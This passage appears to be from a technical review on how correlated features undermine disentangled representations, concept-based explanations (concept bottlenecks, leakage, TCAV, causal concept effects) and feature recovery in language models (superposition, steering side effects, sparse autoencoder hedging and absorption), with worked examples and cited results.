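The conditional objective was tested on CelebA photographs selected so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. A model trained only to predict the labels failed to recognise 49% of the rare non-smiling men. With the conditional objective, the failure rate was 25%. The conditional objective also outperformed the other two objectives when the correlation changed and the images had fewer labels.

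Shuffling works only for features with discrete values, and turning size into a yes-or-no label doesn't solve the problem. Under the bell curve for household objects, size and weight still correlate at 0.48 among objects of above-average size, so latents that record exact size and weight would remain dependent within the "big" group. The objective would push the encoder to record little more than the labels. Funke and colleagues also note that someone has to know in advance which correlations a model shouldn't use.

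### Groups and changes over time

When nobody can label size and weight, other information about the objects may still help. Ghosh and colleagues list auxiliary variables, structure in time or space, and multiple views of the same thing. An auxiliary variable is something known about each example, such as the kind of object or the photo's location. Träuble and colleagues' image pairs are an example of multiple views.

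A small linear example shows why groups help. Suppose two sensors each respond to a different mixture of log volume and log density, so that their readings are x = As for some unknown invertible matrix A. We have one group of fruit and pine cones, and another of furniture and vehicles. In the measurements of Peters and colleagues, volume and density were nearly uncorrelated within each of these groups, although the samples were small. If they are exactly uncorrelated, the covariance matrices of the readings are

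C₁ = A D₁ Aᵀ and C₂ = A D₂ Aᵀ,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and contain the factors' variances in the two groups. One matrix alone is not enough, because many different values of A would produce it. But multiplying one by the inverse of the other gives

C₂C₁⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹.

The columns of A are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it only stretches or shrinks. They are unique up to order and scale if the ratio of the two groups' variances is different for each factor. If volume varies nine times as much among furniture and vehicles as among fruit and pine cones, and density varies twice as much, the two groups are enough to recover both factors. This works even if the factors follow bell curves, in which case ordinary independent component analysis can't separate them. It also works if furniture is bigger and less dense than fruit on average, which makes volume and density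 correlated in the combined data.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to non-linear decoders. Its model, iVAE, replaces the fixed prior of a variational autoencoder with one that depends on the auxiliary variable. The latents must be independent once that variable is known, and the variable must change their distributions in enough different ways.

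Data collected over time can replace a second group. We replace C₂ with the covariance between the readings now and those a moment later. If the factors' fluctuations are unrelated and each persists for a different length of time, the same calculation recovers A.

These methods still assume independence, but only within groups or between fluctuations. The assumption is reasonable for the volume and density of fruit, but not for size and weight, because within a group such as chairs or melons, bigger objects are usually heavier. Applied to these groups, the linear method would return volume and density even if its user wanted size and weight. For liftable man-made objects, whose volume and density correlate at −0.57, it would not reliably return either pair.

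### What experiments add

In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover factors that may affect one another, such as the size and weight of a suitcase. They often use interventions, which are experiments that set a factor from outside and override its usual causes.

We saw that, under a bell curve with a correlation of 0.67, replacing standardised weight m with 1.34v − m, where v is standardised size, leaves the distribution unchanged, so no amount of observation can show which code is right. Suppose an experimenter loads suitcases of many sizes so that each weighs 15 kg. The true weight latent is the same for all of them, but the alternative latent changes with size.

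This reasoning gives an exact result. Let s₁, …, s_k be the factors, and assume that

- each latent is a linear function of the factors plus a constant, and the map from factors to latents is invertible;
- an experiment holds the factor sⱼ at one value, while the other factors still take every combination of values in some small box.

Then any latent that stays constant throughout the experiment equals αsⱼ + β, with α ≠ 0.

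To prove this, we write the latent as w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k + β. If we change one of the other factors within the box and hold the rest fixed, the latent must stay the same, so that factor's weight must be zero. Only wⱼ is left, and it can't also be zero because an invertible map has no latent that is always constant. With one such experiment for each factor, we can recover all of them up to order, scale and offset.

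The proof doesn't use probabilities, so it holds however strongly the factors are correlated, and even if one causes another. It does rely on knowing that a factor stayed constant. Ordinary suitcases sorted by weight would work just as well. But an experimenter can sometimes provide this knowledge without being able to measure the factor, for example by holding a dial still without knowing what it controls.

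*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves results of this kind for polynomial decoders. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows much more general decoders, and interventions that randomise a factor without fixing it. For two factors, its result requires ordinary data, one such intervention on each factor, and a technical condition that rules out coincidences.

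Randomising the weight of suitcases shows why this can work. If the experimenter loads them at random, weight no longer depends on size, so the correlation between the true latents falls from 0.67 to 0. The correlation between the wrong code's latents, v and 1.34v − m, rises to 0.80 if the random weights have the same variance as before. The experiment therefore looks like randomising a single latent, weight, in the right code but not in the wrong one, where the second latent still depends on the first.

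Many of the features people care about are hard to intervene on. Nobody can set a person's height or age, and a collection of photographs from the internet contains few experiments. An attempt to change one feature may also change another, as when enlarging a suitcase makes its frame heavier. Other features are related by definition. If the factors are volume, weight and density, no experiment can vary one while holding the other two fixed, so the three can never take every combination of values in their ranges.

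### The alternatives compared

The guarantees in the table apply only if the assumption holds exactly.

| Assumption | Data needed | Guarantee | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of values can occur | Inputs without labels | Recovers bounded factors if the latents are a linear function of them | Twisted codes have the same support; batches can lack rare combinations |
| Combinations of extreme values occur | The factors themselves, as inputs | Separate units in the cheapest linear autoencoder with non-negative activities | Units mix features when too much of a corner is missing; very rare combinations may have no effect |
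| Swapped latents give valid images | Inputs without labels, and an image generator trained on them | None | The realism penalty can favour common combinations; the wrong swapping rule ruins the code |
| Latents are independent once a labelled feature is known | Labels for the features | Recovers the factors in the linear bell-curve case | Shuffling needs discrete features; coarse labels leave dependence within each group |
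| Factors are independent within groups | At least two groups, or data ordered in time | Recovers linearly mixed factors if their variances change by different ratios | Size and weight remain dependent within groups |
| An experiment holds one factor constant | One experiment per factor | Recovers the factors if the latents are a linear function of them | Nobody can set some features, and experiments may change several at once |

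## What does dependence do to explanations built on named concepts?

Labels are the most direct way to specify which features a model should separate. Two popular methods for explaining image classifiers rely on labels. Both describe a classifier's decisions using features people have named in advance, such as "yellow crown" or "hooked beak". Researchers who study these methods call such features concepts.

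### Two ways to explain a classifier

A concept bottleneck model predicts a label in two steps. One network, the concept encoder, computes a score for each concept from the image. A second network, the head, predicts the label from these scores. A user who sees that the model has missed a bird's yellow crown can correct that score, and the head then makes a new prediction. The usual test dataset is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 labelled concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

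*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. The head can learn from the true concept labels or from the scores of an already trained encoder. The encoder and the head can also learn together, with a weight λ that sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the final label.

Researchers use concept activation vectors to explain classifiers that were not designed around concepts. For example, a researcher runs images with and without neckties through the network and records the activations in one layer. The vector is the direction from the activations without neckties to those with them, and researchers usually find it by fitting a linear classifier to these activations. A test called TCAV measures how often a small step in this direction raises the score of a given class.

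### Learning one concept and using it for two

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) asked whether the encoder's scores are based on the concepts they are named after. They edited a bird's bill out of a photograph, and the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. When they removed the whole head, two of the three predictions remained confident.

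To study the cause, they generated sets of 10,000 images, each showing two to four objects. The six possible shapes included a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They varied the correlation between these two shapes and tested the encoders on images in which shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at weaker correlations too. Test images with the same correlation as the training data didn't reveal the drop in accuracy.

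Heidemann and her coauthors then trained encoders on every pair of shapes, setting the correlation to 1 so that each image contained both shapes or neither. The table shows four of the 15 pairs.

| Pair | Accuracy for the first shape | Accuracy for the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

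These figures are close to what simple shortcuts would produce. Suppose each test image contains two, three or four different shapes, equally often. A model that predicts an icosphere whenever a torus is present would be right about the icosphere 44% of the time. A model that predicts both a sphere and a cylinder whenever either is present would be right about each 72% of the time. The encoders in the last two rows may therefore have learned a composite feature, although other mixtures of the two shapes could give the same accuracy.

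When the cube and the torus always occurred together, accuracy also fell for other shapes. It was only 77.2% for the cylinder, probably because the encoder normally uses some of the same visual features for cubes and cylinders. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy to 98.3%, but cube accuracy stayed at 44%.

The other remedy gave more weight in training to images that contained only one of the correlated shapes. Heidemann and colleagues combined this with separate networks and chose a weight between 12 and 18 for each case.

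| Concept | Correlated with | Correlation | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

At a correlation of 0.94, only about 3% of the images contain just one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 1, none do, so weighting can't help. Real datasets also have many correlated pairs at once, which these experiments did not cover.

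### Leakage and legitimate dependence

Even an accurate concept score can contain information that it shouldn't, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a model's score for "big" is 0.95 for big, heavy objects, 0.85 for big, light ones, 0.15 for small, heavy ones and 0.05 for small, light ones. The score is always right when rounded to yes or no. But its exact value also reveals whether the object is heavy, and the head can learn to use this.

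Some information about weight belongs in the score. In the big/heavy table, the true labels share 0.531 bits, so even a plain yes or no for "big" carries that much information about weight. The leaky score carries the full 1 bit, so the leakage is the remaining 0.469 bits.

Parisini and colleagues define leakage between two concepts through a similar comparison. If c₁ and c₂ are the true labels and ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ the model's scores, the leakage is

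I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) / √(H(ĉ₁) H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂) / √(H(c₁) H(c₂)),

or zero if this is negative. Here H is entropy, and subtracting the second term removes the legitimate dependence. They measure leakage between a concept and the final label in a similar way.

This measure would detect an encoder that gives the same answer for the torus and the icosphere at a correlation of 0.89. If each shape appears in half of the images, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.69, so the leakage is 0.31. At a correlation of 1, both terms are 1 and the leakage is zero, even though the encoder still can't distinguish the shapes.

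Leakage can remain hidden until someone corrects the predicted concepts. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on a synthetic dataset, one passing probabilities to its head and the other passing unbounded scores. Both got about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the labels right. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. The first model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, but the second was 30 percentage points less accurate.

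A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and finds almost no leakage in one of them, but only because that model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Researchers also disagree about whether all leakage is bad. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that datasets rarely have labels for every concept that matters, so a model restricted to the labelled ones will often be inaccurate. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with an additional unlabelled channel reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck. The model was trained to predict correctly after all the concepts had been corrected, and correcting concepts still improved its accuracy. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026),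 in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that users will usually correct only a few concepts. They find that these partial corrections can still make predictions worse after this kind of training, and they add a penalty for any correction that does.

### When one correction should change another belief

Partial corrections can also do harm because errors in dependent concepts tend to occur together. Suppose a photograph gives no sense of scale, and a model classifies a big, heavy suitcase as small and light. A head that predicts whether the object is unusually dense will correctly output "no". If a user corrects only the weight, the description becomes "small and heavy", and the output changes to "yes". The model could have avoided this mistake by also updating its estimate of size.

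Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate the same idea with a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. If a user tells the model that the bird's primary colour is yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely. An ordinary concept bottleneck model leaves the crown's score unchanged.

Their model predicts a joint bell curve for the log-odds of all the concepts, including their correlations. When a user corrects one concept, the expected log-odds of another change by

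(covariance of the two concepts / variance of the corrected one) × (change in the corrected one).

For example, suppose the log-odds of a yellow crown are −0.4, a probability of 40%. Suppose also that they have a correlation of 0.8 with the log-odds of a yellow primary colour, and that both have variance 1. In the paper's main setting, correcting the primary colour raises its log-odds by 2.58, to the edge of a 99% confidence region. The crown's log-odds then rise by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, to 1.66, or a probability of 84%.

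Only the correlations that remain after accounting for the image matter here. If the photograph clearly shows a grey crown, a correction to the bird's primary colour should hardly change the score for crown colour, however often the two colours match in other birds. One version of the model therefore predicts a separate set of correlations for each image. On photographs, it generally benefited more from corrections than a version with fixed correlations.

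Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the models on CUB by correcting the most uncertain concepts first. Before any corrections, the version with separate correlations identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. Its accuracy rose faster with the first few corrections. An older method that predicts concepts one after another matched or overtook it only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, and took 15 times as long to make predictions. The test assumed that users are always right, but a wrong correction would also spread to other concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the approach to already trained models.

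*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the stochastic model also spreads corrections along spurious correlations. It instead arranges the concepts in a causal graph, where correcting one concept affects only those downstream of it. In its experiments, this gave larger gains in accuracy with fewer corrections.

However, restricting corrections in this way can discard useful evidence. Even if size affects weight and not the reverse, a heavy object is more likely to be big. The restriction makes more sense when a user wants to know what would happen if the weight changed, or when the correlation may not hold in new data.

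### Removing the correlation

Correlation makes it harder to change one concept and leave the others alone. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) add a module that makes the axes of one network layer uncorrelated and aligns them with named concepts. They report no loss of accuracy. But uncorrelated axes, like uncorrelated latents, can't match correlated concepts perfectly.

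In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) leave the network unchanged and adjust the concept activation vectors, using a penalty that pushes them towards right angles with one another. Each of their vectors follows the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, so a correlation in the data can make the vectors similar even if the network represents the concepts separately.

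Suppose a layer encodes size and weight on two perpendicular axes, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Big objects are heavier on average, so the vector for "big" has 0.8 units along the weight axis for every unit along the size axis. The vector for "heavy" has the reverse proportions, so the two vectors are only 13 degrees apart. Turning them away from each other by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers the layer's axes. But if those axes were 60 degrees apart, the same procedure would leave each vector 15 degrees from its axis.

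Erogullari and colleagues tested their method by adding timestamps to 40% of the photographs of blond people in CelebA and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with timestamps and a tenth of the rest. A network trained to recognise blond hair learned to rely on the timestamp. The researchers then tried to remove this shortcut by subtracting the timestamp's vector from the activations.

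With the ordinary vector, the network became slightly more accurate on photographs that all had timestamps but much less accurate on clean ones. With the adjusted vector, it did well on both. The ordinary vector probably removed some of the information about hair colour that the network needed, because about 93% of the photographs with timestamps would show blond hair, given CelebA's usual share of blond people.

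The adjustment makes some vectors worse at identifying their concepts. On the original CelebA labels, this happened to the vector for "young", while the one for "pale skin" improved. With a very strong penalty, the vectors were perpendicular but, on average, much worse at identifying their concepts.

### Concepts that look important by association

A concept may seem to influence a classifier only because it often occurs with something that does. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of a bicycle detector trained on street scenes in which bicycles and cars often appear together. An explanation method may report that cars matter, even if editing the cars out of the images leaves the detector's output unchanged. They therefore define a concept's importance by what happens when someone adds or removes it:

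CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here f is the classifier's output, E is an average over images, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the concept C while leaving the other concepts alone.

In a simple test, a network had to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In training, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring a bar didn't change the network's answer, so it had learned to ignore colour. Yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. One possible explanation is that the layer TCAV examined had stopped encoding colour. A linear classifier fitted to detect green bars could then use only their orientation, which would be right 90% of the time, so the vector for "green" would represent "vertical".

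Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with other data. In one test, the network had to distinguish bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. In another, it had to distinguish women from men, and the concept was blond hair. The table compares CaCE with TCAV and with the simple difference in average output between images with and without the concept. For hair, the causal effect is an estimate made using an image generator that changes hair colour.

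| Task and concept | Frequency in the two classes | Causal effect | Difference in average output | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blond hair | 60%, 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, blond hair | 99%, 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

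TCAV measures how often a concept raises a score, not by how much, so its values aren't directly comparable with the causal effects. Still, TCAV values of about 0.75 went with effects between 0 and 0.13, which makes TCAV a poor guide to whether a concept matters. Correlated concepts can matter, however. When the correlation was very strong, the networks did rely on colour, the pasted object and blond hair.

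Measuring the causal effect requires pairs of images that differ in only one concept. Goyal and colleagues generated such pairs with a variational autoencoder that receives the concept as an input. For the bars with the strongest correlation, the autoencoder gave an estimated effect of 0.59 when it generated both images, close to the true 0.58, but only 0.30 when it started from a real image. They warn that a generator trained on correlated data may add cars when used to add bicycles, so this approach depends on how well the generator separates the concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need such pairs for training.

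## What does dependence do to features found inside language models?

The methods in the previous section start from features that people have already named and labelled. Language models learn from text without such labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards which features a model represents. Each layer of the model turns a piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the activations h(x) for a text x are approximately a sum of feature directions,

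h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d,

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the text and wᵢ is its direction.

Dependence can mix features at two stages. The model may give dependent features similar directions, and the tools researchers use to find those directions may mix features that the model represents separately.

### More features than dimensions

A space with 1,000 dimensions can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, where reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

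In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small models, mostly with features that were rare and independent. In that setting, interference between features is noise. The model limits it by spreading the features' directions apart, and filters out much of the rest with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that interference can help when features are correlated. Their autoencoder compresses d yes-or-no features into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and reconstructs feature i as

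f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal from the feature itself, the sum is the interference, and bᵢ is a constant that the network learns.

Suppose, leaving aside the constants, that such an autoencoder has a single number in which to store both "big" and "heavy". It could give the two features opposite directions, 1 and −1. The ReLU then makes the reconstruction perfect for an object with only one of the features, but for a big, heavy object the two signals cancel and the autoencoder reconstructs neither. It could instead give both features the same direction, with length 0.71. Each feature of a big, heavy object then gets ½ from its own signal and ½ from interference, for the correct total of 1. But the autoencoder reconstructs a beach ball, which is big and not heavy, as half big and half heavy.

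The better choice depends on how often the features occur together. The table gives the average squared error, added up over the two features.

| Data | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Big/heavy table, with 90% agreement | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Independent features, each present in 5% of cases | 0.005 | 0.048 |

For the dependent features, the better code is the "bigness" composite from earlier.

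Prieto and colleagues generalise this with principal component analysis. If the data vary along only m dimensions, a linear autoencoder with m latents can reconstruct them perfectly. Once the averages are subtracted, the interference on feature i is then exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is the part of the signal that the feature's own weights don't reconstruct. Real data only approximately vary along m dimensions, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to filter out.

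Sharing directions also needs smaller weights. In the example, the squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1 when the directions are the same and 2 when they are opposite. In general, the total is about m, the number of dimensions, for the shared solution and about d, the number of features, for the one that filters out interference. With 200 dimensions and 10,000 features, the totals are about 200 and 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing.

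### Words that help to reconstruct one another

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on word lists from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each word's presence or absence is a feature, so the true features are known.

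The autoencoders used interference constructively. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reconstructed value was 0.2 instead of 1, but words like "December" raised it. The autoencoder explained more than half of the variance in "Beatles" and the band members' surnames in real text, but almost none when each word occurred alone. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out samples that contained the word.

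The autoencoder thus infers "Beatles" largely from the words that usually accompany it. The ReLU and a negative constant prevent most false positives when those words appear without it, but they also weaken the reconstruction when a word appears in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues found that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, without related words such as "barometric".

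Correlation also shaped the directions. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The raw word counts gave the same circle. Words about similar topics formed clusters when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions. They were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when weight decay was added.

These patterns depend on a shortage of dimensions, because a model with enough dimensions does not have to merge correlated features. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, the features' directions formed a circle when there were fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were at right angles to each other.

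A sensible arrangement of features doesn't show that the model represents each one accurately. Words for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance still appeared in the right clusters. Their positions reflected the words around them more than anything the model had stored about them individually.

Meaningful arrangements can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. A linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network needed coordinates to do the task. The same could be true of size and weight in a language model if predicting text requires comparing objects by each.

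A word-list autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, as Prieto and colleagues acknowledge. They also found the same clusters and circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, but they had trained it to record which words had already appeared, a task close to the autoencoder's.

### Agreement between training runs

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that correlation between features makes different models entangle them in more similar ways. Their networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it, and had to name the class with the most evidence. In one set of experiments, seven classes shared two dimensions.

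The comparison covered 45 pairs of training runs for each of three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements of features differed widely between runs. They were more similar when the inputs came in correlated pairs, and nearly identical apart from rotation when all the classes were correlated in a ring. A small input change designed to fool one network also fooled the other 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with correlated pairs and 98% with the ring.

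But the correlated pairs ended up at right angles, whereas the correlated words in the autoencoders had similar directions. The difference probably comes from the task. A network trained to identify which of two classes has more evidence must represent them separately, especially if they often occur together. An autoencoder can merge features that almost always agree and still reconstruct its input with little added error. So we can't predict from a correlation alone whether a network will give two features similar directions.

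In image classifiers, the directions for different classes also followed similar patterns across runs, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. Stevinson and colleagues did not test language models. If the result holds for them too, models trained on similar text should mix similar features, and a correction developed for one model might work for another.

### Language models and human ratings

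Kozlowski and Boutyline compared directions inside language models with the word-rating survey described earlier. They used two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and got similar results with two Qwen models.

To get a vector for a word such as "army", they put it into four prompts, including a request to define it, and averaged the model's activations. They took these from a layer about 30% of the way through the small model and halfway through the large one. They then built an axis for each of the 32 rating scales by averaging the differences between the word vectors in ten pairs of opposites. The pairs for good–bad included "good" and "bad", and "great" and "terrible".

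On every scale, a word's position along the axis correlated with its average human rating, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. Kozlowski and Boutyline also measured the similarity between axes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When human ratings on two scales were strongly correlated, their axes tended to have a high cosine similarity.

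An earlier study by Kozlowski and colleagues measured this match in the embedding matrix, the table that gives each word a vector before the model has processed any context. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the cosine similarities between 28 axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlations in the survey. Most of the similarities were modest, with many below 0.05 and many others between 0.1 and 0.3, which corresponds to angles of 73 to 84 degrees. The axes therefore follow the pattern of human associations but are further apart than the survey correlations might suggest.

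Kozlowski and Boutyline also ran a principal component analysis on the 32 axes. The top three components explained more than 45% of the variance in the small Llama model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the axes were at right angles to each other. Together, these components defined a space similar to the one defined by the survey's top three. Only the first component, which runs from good to bad, closely matched its survey counterpart individually.

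The way the axes were built could explain some of their similarity. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for softness and goodness. If the soft words in the ten pairs are also more pleasant than the hard ones, by 0.3 units of goodness for each unit of softness, the soft–hard axis will have a cosine similarity of 0.29 with goodness. The same problem made concept activation vectors for correlated concepts similar. Averaging over ten pairs doesn't remove this bias if most of them share it. One could test for it by adding pairs in which the soft word is the unpleasant one, such as "flabby" and "firm".

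### Steering one feature moves others

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature direction to its activations. If two directions aren't at right angles, steering along one also moves the activations along the other. For a word with activation vector w, Kozlowski and Boutyline used

w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ u,

where u is the steering axis scaled to length 1. The word's position on a second axis then changes by 0.33‖w‖ times the cosine similarity of the two axes. At a similarity of 0.3, the word moves 30% as far along the second axis as along the first.

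Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether this geometry predicts the models' answers. They asked the models whether they associated a word more with, for example, "soft" or "hard", and measured the probability of each answer. They then steered the word along each of the other 31 axes and asked again. The answers changed roughly in proportion to the cosine similarities. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" also made "soft" more likely.

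The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. This kind of steering therefore seems to have less effect on the large model in general, so the smaller side effects don't necessarily mean that its features are more independent. In the earlier study, steering the embeddings of the smallest Gemma model changed answers on the most closely aligned scales by about 10 percentage points on average.

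The experiment doesn't resolve the doubt about how the axes were built. If the soft–hard axis contains some goodness because of the words chosen to build it, adding the axis will make a word seem better even in a model that represents softness and goodness separately.

One could remove the side effect by subtracting the shared part of the steering vector. For two axes with a cosine similarity of 0.3, this leaves 91% of the intended movement. Removing the overlap with all 31 other axes could reduce the movement much more, and may also change what the axis means. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, a transformation that removes correlations across the whole vocabulary, the average correlation between the models' word positions and human ratings fell by about 20%.

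Whether the side effect is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the model to describe a more beautiful piano may be happy for the piano to sound softer too, since people associate beauty with softness. But finding out how beauty alone affects the model's answers requires the other features to stay fixed.

### Why sparsity rewards merging

A researcher has to choose a feature before building an axis for it. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without using labels. The encoder turns the model's activations into a much longer list of latents, most of which are zero for any given input. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by the latent's value.

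L0 is the average number of active latents. Some sparse autoencoders fix L0 directly, while others add a penalty, such as the sum of all activations, to the reconstruction error. Both methods encourage the autoencoder to use few latents. Variational autoencoder training encourages independent latents instead, but dependent features cause problems for sparse autoencoders too.

Suppose a language model represents "big" and "heavy" by two perpendicular unit vectors. One sparse autoencoder has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for "big and heavy", "big but light" and "heavy but small". Both reconstruct every object perfectly, and a ReLU encoder can compute all the latents. For a big, heavy object, the first autoencoder uses two latents with activations of 1 each, while the second uses one latent with an activation of √2 (about 1.41).

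| Size and weight agree | L0, separate | L0, merged | Sum of activations, separate | Sum of activations, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The merged code is sparser in every row, even when the features are independent, and its advantage grows as they become more dependent. But it needs an extra latent, which might be more useful for another feature. Two independent features that each occur in 1% of inputs occur together in only one input in 10,000, so a latent for the combination would barely improve sparsity. If the two features always occurred together, the improvement would be a hundred times as large.

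### Hedging and absorption

Mixing can also arise without any reward for sparsity, simply because there are too few latents. Suppose an autoencoder has a latent that is 1 for big objects and 0 for others, but has no latent for weight. To reduce its error, it can add some of the "heavy" direction to the latent for "big". The best amount is the slope of a regression of "heavy" on "big", which is 0.8 for the big/heavy table. The latent's direction is then

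big + 0.8 × heavy,

and its cosine similarity with the true direction for "big" is only 0.78. With the 73% agreement of real household objects, the slope would be 0.46. It would be zero for independent features and negative for negatively correlated ones.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect "feature hedging" in 2025. Some hedging seems hard to avoid, because a model probably has more features than any practical sparse autoencoder has latents.

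Feature absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an accurate code would use two latents for a golden retriever. But the autoencoder can add the "dog" direction to the latent for golden retrievers and switch the "dog" latent off for them. The reconstruction is still perfect, with one active latent instead of two. The "dog" latent then responds to poodles and beagles but not to golden retrievers.

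Absorption relies on a gap in the support, meaning a combination of features that never occurs. Every golden retriever is a dog, so the latent for "golden retriever" can also contain "dog" without ever adding "dog" to something that isn't one. This wouldn't work for "heavy" and "big", because some heavy objects are small. If the latent for "heavy" also contained "big", it would reconstruct a lead fishing weight as a big object.

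### Mixing that follows the sign of the correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, examine what happens when L0 is too low, even when there are enough latents. Their toy model has five features at right angles to one another, each active in 40% of inputs, so an average of two are active at a time. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

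With L0 set to the correct value of 2, the sparse autoencoder recovered all five features. When training started from the correct solution but with L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature, but nothing from one another. With correlations of −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of the first feature, and with no correlation, no features mixed.

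Negative mixing could be particularly confusing in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect that such mixing contributes to the disappointing results of steering with sparse autoencoders. Adding a mixed latent can push the model towards combinations that did not appear in its training data, and the negative of a feature may not mean anything.

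They also prove a result for two features and two latents when only one latent can be active at a time. This is a strict limit on L0, unlike the penalty in the earlier example. In the big/heavy table, separate latents then miss one of the two features for every big, heavy object, so their average squared error is 0.45. If we turn the latent for "big" halfway towards "heavy", the error is zero for those objects and 0.5 for the 5% of objects that are big and light, so the average falls to 0.025.

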